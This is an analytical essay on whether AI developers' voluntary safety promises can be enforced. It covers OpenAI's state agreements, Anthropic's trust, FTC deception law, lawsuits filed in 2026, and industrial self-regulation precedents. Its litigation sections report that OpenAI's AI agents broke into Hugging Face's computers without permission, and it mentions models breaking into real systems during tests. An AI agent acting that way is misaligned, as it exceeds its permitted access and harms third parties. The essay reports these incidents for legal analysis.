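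OpenAI's lawyers might dispute how firm some of the terms are. The agreement lists them under "Representations", which often means statements of fact, but introduces them with "It is therefore agreed". The court clause and the ban on ending the agreement unilaterally make it hard to read the document as just a description of OpenAI's plans. Only the two parties have rights under it, so a campaign group can't sue to enforce it.

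One of the commitments has already raised a question of interpretation. Delaware gave the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors who didn't also sit on the for-profit company's board. Kolter was the first, and Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 apparently provided the second, about a month before the deadline. But under the California text, "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter (the NFP is the nonprofit) will serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, that required an existing director to leave the for-profit company's board, and Christiano was not a director when the parties signed the text. California's attorney general, not OpenAI, decides whether his appointment is sufficient, and could reasonably accept it.

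Officials also have access to more information than the public. Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior staff of the for-profit company must be available every quarter. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major changes, such as a change of control. OpenAI has not published the contract underlying the safety committee's approval right, but it must give the attorney general a copy. When Not For Private Gain reviewed each commitment in September 2026, it often had to presume that OpenAI was complying. It rated the company "potentially noncompliant" on several commitments, including the duty to consider only the mission on safety questions, because of the Hugging Face break-in.

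Opinions differed from the start on whether the deal would matter. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, thought the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony counts against Weissman's view, but nobody yet knows what the attorneys general would do if management defied the committee.

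Enforcement depends heavily on the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain quotes Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, as saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". But state attorneys general have many other duties and limited technical staff, and in both states they are elected, so their successors may have other priorities.

### What Musk's lawsuit showed about private enforcement

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a private citizen. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and sued in August 2024, claiming that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by becoming a profit-making business. In a charitable trust, someone holds property for a charitable purpose, and there is usually no individual beneficiary who can complain if the holder misuses it.

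For some time, it was unclear whether Musk could sue. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, strongly indicated in March 2025 that she would be inclined to block OpenAI's planned conversion if his donations had created a trust. Without a trust, he would have no standing. In January 2026, she ruled that he could go to trial. Her reasoning, in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, began with California's old rule that only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. The state's Supreme Court relaxed that rule in 1964 for people with a "special interest" in the trust, partly because attorneys general can't watch every charity. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor who has created a trust has such an interest.

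That ruling helps very few people. The 1964 court wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public, and someone who merely fears what OpenAI might build belongs to the general public. Even a donor must show that the gift had a specific purpose. Musk said he had attached two conditions to his gifts, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that its work would be open source. The judge found enough evidence for a trial on whether he had attached them. Neither condition required OpenAI to test a model or delay its release.

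The trial lasted three weeks, and the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the nine jurors didn't get past the first question on the verdict form. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it. Musk needed to show that he could not reasonably have discovered the breach more than three years before he sued, and OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in 2019. He said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

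Musk's case against OpenAI therefore left open whether the company had broken its promises. Time limits are awkward for this sort of claim because a company can move away from its mission over several years, in steps that each look too small to justify a lawsuit. By the time the change is obvious, it may be too late to sue over the early steps. Musk also ran a competitor, which let OpenAI's lawyers present the lawsuit as an attack on a rival. Few people have donated enough to bring a case like this and can also afford it, and those who do may well have motives of their own.

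Even so, a failed claim can produce evidence that helps the attorneys general decide where to look. Besides Kolter's testimony, the lawsuit brought out private notes, seen by the court, in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, worried in 2017 about claiming a commitment to the nonprofit that might turn out to be "a lie".

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no controlling nonprofit. Its main structural protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold special Class T shares that let them choose directors. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that the trust would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned public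 offering, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and their shares carry no right to its profits.

A trust with the right to appoint most of a company's directors can still lack a majority if it leaves a seat empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats in early October, four of which were the trust's to fill. One of those four had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by appointing someone, but nothing suggests that anyone outside Anthropic could have made them do so.

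#### Who can change or end it

The certificate in force before the offering allowed the trust's shares to be converted into ordinary ones only if the trust and large majorities of other shareholders consented. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. The company presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, which is a fair concern with a new kind of institution whose trustees choose their own successors.

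The public offering makes it clearer who might hold such a majority. Anthropic's seven co-founders will jointly control a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Employees will get another class of shares that can vote only on a limited set of matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the chief executive and the president, who are both founders, could help override a body that exists partly to check their management. The founders would need the employees' support, which is a real obstacle, but employees might side with management, as OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly sided with their chief executive in 2023.

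#### Who could sue to uphold it

Who can enforce these obligations depends on who has breached them. If Anthropic refused to seat a director whom the trust had elected, the trustees would have a strong case, because they are shareholders and the certificate clearly gives them the right to elect that director. They could enforce this right as any other shareholder could enforce a vote, using the Delaware Court of Chancery's fast procedure for disputes over who is validly a director.

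If the trustees did nothing while Anthropic released a dangerous model, enforcement would be much harder. Anthropic organised the trust as a purpose trust, which pursues an aim and has no named beneficiaries. Its lawyers explained in 2023 that the company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. The company is unlikely to sue trustees for being too lenient with it. Large shareholders might, but many would prefer lenient trustees.

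An attorney general's power to protect a charity's beneficiaries probably doesn't extend to a private purpose trust. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers, but this drastic remedy is rarely used and would be poorly suited to a dispute about one model.

These questions were harder to answer because neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public in early October, when loops called on Anthropic to publish both. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, also described the trust as opaque. The offering has made the trust less so, since the registration statement warns investors on its cover that the structure is "novel" and sets out who elects whom. The offering also makes Anthropic answerable to investors for misleading statements about the trust,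 but that duty does not require the company to keep the arrangement.

### A guardian that does nothing

At both companies, a separate body is responsible for protecting the mission and could probably get a court's help if management openly defied it. The two arrangements differ most when that body is passive or too close to the people it oversees.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who protects the mission? | The nonprofit's board and its safety committee | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
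| Who can sue if management defies them? | The nonprofit or an attorney general | The trustees |
| Who can sue if they fail to act? | An attorney general | The company, or large long-standing shareholders |
| Can insiders rewrite the arrangement? | Partly, after notice to the attorneys general; California must consent to ending its agreement | Probably, if founders and employees vote together |

OpenAI's arrangement is easier to enforce for the public's benefit than Anthropic's, because an official with no stake in the company can act when its directors won't. The official has this power because OpenAI began as a charity and needed permission to restructure. Anthropic never needed such permission, and the next developer to adopt a trust or a safety committee probably won't either.

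Anthropic's trust may still provide better routine oversight than OpenAI's nonprofit. Its trustees own no shares in the company, while most of the nonprofit's directors also help run OpenAI's business. An attorney general can do little to stop a release if they learn of the problem only afterwards. But the trustees' independence depends on their character and how they are appointed, and Anthropic could add a firmer safeguard. Delaware lets the creators of a purpose trust name a person to enforce it, and Anthropic could give that role to someone who owns no shares and doesn't answer to the founders.

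## Can a broken safety promise be punished as deception?

Almost nobody outside Anthropic can force its trustees to act, but a regulator could punish the company for telling customers or investors that it had tested a model when it hadn't, even if no law required the test. A voluntary safety promise can gain legal force this way because other people rely on it when they make decisions.

The main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect decisions about a product.

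The FTC doesn't need to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. Materiality may be the hardest element to prove for AI safety. A student choosing a chatbot may not care how its developer tests for help with biological weapons, while a hospital that gives an AI agent access to its records probably cares whether the agent stays within its permitted limits. The FTC normally presumes that express claims are material, but few customers read a company's safety framework.

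A developer might also argue that its framework isn't advertising. Nike made a similar argument when Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued it over press releases and letters to universities that defended conditions in its suppliers' factories. Kasky claimed that they contained false statements. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the statements were commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own business to people who might buy its shoes. Nike settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. By the court's reasoning, a blog post about safety testing could count as commercial speech, especially if the developer's sales staff send it to customers.

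States have their own consumer protection laws. Florida's definition of deception is close to the FTC's, but the misleading conduct must also be to the consumer's detriment, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the Florida Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, including those the company should have known about. The FTC generally can't seek fines for deception until a company breaks an earlier order. Consumers can't sue under section 5, but they can under most state laws.

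### How privacy policies became enforceable

In the late 1990s, no general American law required a website to have a privacy policy. Companies published them to reassure customers, much as AI developers later published safety frameworks. In 1998 the FTC accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of breaking its promise not to give members' details to outsiders without permission. GeoCities settled, and the FTC later brought many similar cases.

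In 2002 the FTC accused Microsoft of overstating the security of Passport, its sign-in service, although the agency knew of no breach. Microsoft agreed to run a written security programme and to have an independent professional assess it every two years. An AI developer that advertised a test it had skipped could face a similar case even if its model never harmed anyone.

Joint pledges can lead to deception cases too. Under an arrangement called Safe Harbor, American companies could volunteer to follow European privacy principles. The FTC pursued dozens of companies that falsely claimed to participate in it or its successor. If a company signed the White House accord and told customers it was complying, but had never hired an auditor, it would be making the same kind of false claim.

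#### Facebook's ten years from promise to penalty

In December 2009 Facebook changed its site so that some information users might have marked as private, such as their lists of friends, became public. It also told users they could restrict posts to friends, but apps their friends used could still collect the information. The FTC charged Facebook with deception, and the company settled. The final order, issued in 2012, imposed no fine, but it prohibited further misrepresentations and required a privacy programme, with an outside assessment every two years for 20 years.

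Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to make the assessments. In its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The developer had collected data on up to 87 million people.

PwC's job was to check management's assertion that the controls worked, and Facebook had chosen those controls. An assessor can do this competently and still miss the main way data is getting out. In 2013 PwC found only limited evidence that Facebook checked how some device makers handled users' data, but the public did not learn this until 2018.

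In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order, about 9 percent of its revenue for the previous year. A new order also changed how the company governs privacy:

- A committee of independent directors oversees privacy, and removing a member takes a supermajority vote.
- Designated compliance officers run the programme, and only the committee can remove them.
- Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance, with possible criminal penalties for a false certification.
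- The outside assessor must do its own testing and cannot rely mainly on what management says.

Facebook thus ended up with named people in charge, a written mandate and some independent authority, which AI companies' voluntary safety structures often lack. It accepted these requirements after breaking a promise to its users and an order from the FTC. The stricter assessments seem to have worked better, since the FTC cited gaps found by a new assessor when it proposed tightening the order again in 2023.

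Even so, two of the five commissioners voted against the 2019 settlement, partly because it left Facebook's business model alone. The settlement also came almost ten years after the original changes. A similar case about an AI model would probably end long after the model was out of use.

### Values too vague to be false

Companies accused of deception often reply that their statements were puffery, meaning praise or promises so general that no reasonable person would treat them as facts. Two appeals court decisions show how well this defence can work for statements about ethics and compliance. Both cases involved investors, but similar limits apply in consumer cases.

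The first case began when Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 2010, after an inquiry prompted by a contractor's harassment complaint found that he had submitted inaccurate expense reports. Shareholders sued, claiming that HP's published code of ethics, which Hurd had promoted, misled them. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit called such a code "inherently aspirational". HP's code described how its people should behave without promising that they always did, so Hurd's misconduct did not make it false.

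*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) is closer to AI governance because it concerned a company's internal controls. Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had policies and procedures for following Medicare's rules. In January 2016, regulators found serious failures and barred it from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans. The Second Circuit ruled that the statements were too generic for investors to rely on, and described the lawsuit as an attempt to "recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud". A developer that says only that it has "processes for evaluating dangerous capabilities" could expect a similar ruling.

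Investors did better against Massey Energy, a coal company, after an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 workers in 2010. Massey had repeatedly promoted its safety record and published a rate of working time lost to accidents. Shareholders alleged that the real rate was higher. In 2012 a federal judge in West Virginia let their case proceed, and it later settled for $265 million. A court can check an accident rate against accident records, which it can't do with a claim that a company values safety.

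#### Why precise promises are riskier

The puffery defence gives companies a reason to make their safety promises vague. An investigator could compare a model's score on the MASK test with xAI's limit for dishonesty, and a court could decide whether xAI was right that the limit didn't cover coding models. But it would be almost impossible to disprove Google DeepMind's statement that its safeguards may depend on what other developers do.

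A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer Google DeepMind's wording, although xAI's is more useful to anyone trying to judge a model's safety. Saying nothing would carry even less legal risk, unless the silence made some other claim misleading. Large customers who want details put some pressure on companies to say more, as do laws such as SB 53, which also bans misleading statements about safety.

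A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. The FTC has set one limit on this. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, of unfairly applying a weaker privacy policy to data the company had already collected from customers. That principle protects people who have already given a company something, so it would be hard to extend to a safety framework. A developer that lowers its standards for next year's model isn't changing the terms for anything its users have already given it.

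Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge would therefore be hard to challenge as deception. A regulator would have to argue that the pledge misled people while it was in force, even though the policy's own terms allowed the board to change it.

### The inquiries and lawsuits of 2026

| Action | Legal theory | What it seeks | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC demands to Anthropic and OpenAI | Possible violations of consumer protection law | Documents and testimony | Investigation; demands sent on 14 October |
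| Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman | Deceptive and unfair practices, negligence and other state claims | Penalties, damages and court orders, including limits on new models | Filed in June; request for a temporary injunction filed on 28 September |
| Lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in | Violation of California's computer crime law | An order to stop OpenAI's agents hacking again | Complaint dated 29 September |
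| Lawsuit by Public Citizen and three other nonprofits | Violation of California's Unfair Competition Law | A freeze on developing the most advanced models | Filed on 12 November; no ruling or response by the next day |
| Anthropic's prospectus | Possible securities claims over misleading statements | Damages for investors, if they sue | Amended on 10 November, before the planned share sale |

The FTC's inquiry most closely resembles the privacy cases. A spokesperson told CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026) that the agency was looking into potential consumer protection violations, but declined to say more. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites an anonymous source who told Axios that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials.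 Investigators could use the marketing materials to establish what the companies told customers, and the incident records to check whether it was true. Axios later reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

The FTC has not accused either company of deception. If it does, the most likely first result is a settlement with an order like Facebook's in 2012. Such an order could turn parts of a voluntary safety programme into duties backed by fines.

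#### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida has gone further and sued OpenAI, alleging that it falsely claimed ChatGPT went through adequate safety testing "while actively undermining safety in the pursuit of profit". The complaint's main example is GPT-4o, released in May 2024. According to the state, OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day, cut months of testing to one week, and released the model after Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

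Florida also cites OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework as evidence of what proper testing would have involved, alleging that it required extensive evaluation by highly qualified experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems. OpenAI could respond that this requirement didn't apply because it rated GPT-4o as medium risk. In a separate negligence claim, the state argues that OpenAI voluntarily assumed a duty of care when it chose to sell ChatGPT in Florida.

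Some other statements Florida cites are much weaker evidence. News From The States reported that the complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, which describes ChatGPT as "Built with safety in mind". OpenAI can plausibly call that puffery, along with the claim that safety is core to its mission. Whether testing was "adequate" is also a matter of opinion unless the state can connect the word to something more definite. But several of the case's ten counts do not depend on a false statement. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists strict liability and public nuisance among them.

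A federal judge returned the lawsuit to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety or letting minors in Florida use it (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). In the motion, he argues that OpenAI's leaders have themselves asked the government "to tie them to the mast".

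The ban on misrepresentation fits a deception claim well, but the request about new models goes much further. OpenAI could stop deceiving people about safety by saying less about it, without making any model safer. To get independent guardrails, Florida will probably have to rely on its claims that OpenAI's conduct is dangerous or unfair, regardless of what the company said about it.

#### Two lawsuits that need no broken promise

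Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of knowingly accessing another company's computers without permission. LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the case meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

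LASST has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", but it doesn't have to show that the company broke a safety promise. OpenAI will presumably deny acting knowingly if nobody there told the agents to attack. LASST may also have to explain why it can sue over an intrusion into Hugging Face's computers.

LASST and Gerstein Harrow, the law firm that worked with it on that case, are also among the lawyers on the November lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. That complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies heavily on the companies' warnings about AI. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", and argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm. The practices it calls unlawful include developing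 artificial general intelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

To sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property, a requirement that voters added for private plaintiffs in 2004. Under a 2023 decision of the state's Supreme Court, an organisation may be able to meet this requirement by showing that it diverted staff and resources to fight the practice. The remedy will be even harder to win, because a judge may well decide that freezing an industry's research is a job for the legislature.

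The November case also shows that candour carries a legal risk. On 10 November, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the insurance industry to cover. Two days later, the nonprofits quoted the warning in a lawsuit against the company. But Anthropic had good reason to give the warning, because securities law can punish a company for leaving out a serious risk.

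### Promises to investors

Anthropic's registration statement for its planned share sale is subject to stricter rules than its blog. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood or misleading omission when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and usually don't have to show that they read the document. Anthropic's directors and the banks selling the shares could also be liable, unless they investigated carefully.

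In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement may be misleading if it leaves out important facts about its basis. Investors might therefore have a case if a developer told them it believed its safeguards were adequate but left out that its own testers had found a serious weakness.

A company can also mislead investors by describing a problem as a future risk after it has already happened. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, accused Facebook of telling investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it already knew that someone had. Facebook paid $100 million to settle in 2019, separately from its FTC penalty. An AI company whose models have broken into real systems during tests would be unwise to tell investors only that this could happen.

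A careful prospectus can protect the company as well as investors. If Anthropic tells investors that its safety policy is voluntary and may change, they will find it hard to argue later that a change deceived them. Investors who win recover money for a fall in the share price. The court would not order the company to run a safety test, and members of the public who own no shares would get nothing.

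### Promises in contracts

A safety promise is easiest to enforce when a customer has it written into a contract. A bank's contract could require a developer to test each update before installing it and report security incidents within a day, and could let the bank cancel if the developer fails to do either. The bank could also sue for its losses. Most individual users have much less protection because they accept standard terms that often limit what they can recover.

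Promises published elsewhere are less reliable. After Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for research, passengers argued that the airline's privacy policy was a contract. A federal judge in Minnesota disagreed in 2004, treating the policy as a broad statement of company policy. Users of AI products are making a related argument in a lawsuit over a November 2025 data breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that they claim an "implied contract" to protect their information. That argument would be harder to apply to tests for catastrophic risks, which have little to do with any individual customer's account.

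A government buyer can also use the False Claims Act, under which a contractor that knowingly makes false claims to get federal money can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. The broken requirement must have been important to the decision to pay, so the government should make a safety test an explicit condition of the contract. If officials knew that a test had been skipped and paid anyway, the case would be much weaker.

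The act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. Brian Markus, a former cybersecurity director at the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, accused the company of misrepresenting its compliance with federal security requirements. Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022, and Markus received $2.61 million. An engineer who knew that an AI developer had charged the government for a safety test it never ran could bring the same kind of case, even if SB 53's whistleblower protections didn't apply.

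## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Legal action over a false safety claim usually starts after the damage is done. Other hazardous industries have tried to prevent the damage by regulating themselves, some for more than forty years. Nuclear power companies seem to have done this well. Chemical companies, whose efforts researchers have studied most closely, had mixed results.

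### Chemicals: codes without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent in 1980, and most didn't distinguish one company from another. The industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a mandatory safety and environmental programme that its members adopted in 1989.

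The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could achieve by using less office paper. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment that no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but hadn't done so by the time of the first large study.

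In that study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used a federal register of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry.

The firms that joined Responsible Care were already dirtier than comparable firms, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was statistically significant in the main models, but not in a stricter one that controlled for fixed differences between firms. The stricter model had little statistical power because few firms joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that membership didn't help. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same years,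 so the association could have reported large reductions even if the programme had achieved nothing.

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69 percent, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. I would not rely on the exact figure.

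Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, and the reduction appears only after adjusting statistically for the kinds of firm that join. A different method, which matched similar plants, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the same research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, explain why accidents might fall when emissions don't. Accidents raise a company's liability and insurance costs, and closer attention from managers can prevent them. Cutting pollution often takes new equipment, and some of the chemicals involved had no legal limits. So companies kept the promises that also saved them money. By the same logic, an AI developer has a strong commercial reason to stop its agents from deleting a customer's files, and a weaker one to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm strangers.

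#### Adding outside certification

The association tried peer review from 1996, with little success. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that when campaigners contacted plants in 1998, only a quarter were willing and able to share information that the programme required them to make public. From 2005 the association required outside certifiers to check members' management practices, with certification renewed every three years.

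Certification doesn't seem to have changed much either. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so a study could easily miss a modest improvement. But the certifiers checked management systems, and a company can have a well-run system for meeting undemanding targets.

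### Nuclear power: inspectors, grades and a regulator

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave the most detailed account of INPO's methods in 2011, when it considered whether oil companies should copy them.

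At that time INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant, and a week or two on the report. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO matched industry salaries and had a budget of $99 million in 2010.

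INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, although no site had received one since the late 1980s. The utilities' shared insurer also charged less for well-graded sites. If a utility had left INPO, the insurer's board would quickly have discussed dropping its coverage, but none ever left.

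INPO's authority took years to establish. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and letters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

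In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees considers the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' situation after Three Mile Island, when another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. Rees gives some of the credit to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" (quoted in King and Lenox).

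INPO's success is harder to measure than Responsible Care's failure because every nuclear utility joined, leaving researchers no non-members for comparison. Plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns in later decades, but federal rules also tightened after 1979 and operators gained experience. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the government watchdog group POGO accused the NRC of giving in to the industry and leaving it to regulate itself. The public also couldn't see INPO's grades, so outsiders had to trust that its private meetings were working.

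#### Escalating sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite offered a theory that fits this case, in which enforcement is a pyramid. A regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion and moves up through warnings and fines to criminal charges and the loss of a licence. Most cases should end near the bottom, but only because companies know the regulator can impose harsher penalties. A regulator whose only penalty is closing a company down will rarely use it, and companies soon realise this.

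Their version of enforced self-regulation fits inside the pyramid, and SB 53 is a partial example of it. A company writes rules suited to its own operations, the regulator approves them, and an internal compliance unit applies them. Breaking those rules then becomes an offence. In Braithwaite's original proposal, the head of the compliance unit also had to tell the regulator whenever management overruled the unit. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require anyone to tell a regulator when the chief executive overrules the Safety Advisory Group.

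### Which companies keep a promise to police themselves?

Companies can also create safety structures mainly for show. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this idea by studying how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but was vague about what employers had to do, so many set up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which visibly signaled compliance whether or not hiring and promotion changed. She later found that judges often accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking how well they worked.

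Edelman didn't think the structures were always just a formality, since the people who staff them may push for real change. An AI company's safety committee could remain a formality or push for real change, and it isn't possible to predict which from its charter alone.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to policing their own compliance with environmental law. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through.

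One possible reason surveillance helped while threats didn't is that a manager facing a specific threat makes a promise to end it, then loses interest once the threat has passed. Regular inspections continue after the promise. The study can't rule out other differences between the plants, but its result for poor compliers weakens the hope that voluntary commitments will reform the most careless AI developers.

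### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on aircraft manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work, because they know the designs and the agency has too few experts of its own. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling praised the practice as an example of industry and government sharing experts, and mentioned Boeing.

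The two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, exposed weaknesses in having Boeing employees review designs for the FAA. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. Some of the reviewers had known of problems. According to Business Jet Traveler, the House Transportation Committee found that one of them raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but didn't pass them to the FAA, and the design didn't change enough. The FAA later sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on the reviewers, Claims Journal (2020) reported.

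Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reported a House committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the House report, but its central facts are hard to dismiss. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters that the plane was "compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America.

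Boeing's reviewers had expertise, access and a formal duty to the regulator, but they depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. A safety researcher who assesses their own employer's model is in a similar position. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in who reviews aircraft for manufacturers and banned the companies from interfering with those reviewers.

### Requiring a plan

Governments can also regulate how a company manages a hazard. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, contrast this with requiring a particular technology or a measurable result. Requiring a technology works best when companies are alike, and requiring a result works best when inspectors can measure it. When companies differ and results are hard to measure, a regulator can require each company to study its own hazards, write a plan and follow it. The regulator still has to be able to tell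 a good plan from a bad one.

After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to prepare a "safety case" describing each installation's hazards and how they would control them. American regulators wanted a similar system, but the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, resisted it for years. It became mandatory only after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Differences in rules probably explain at least some of that gap.

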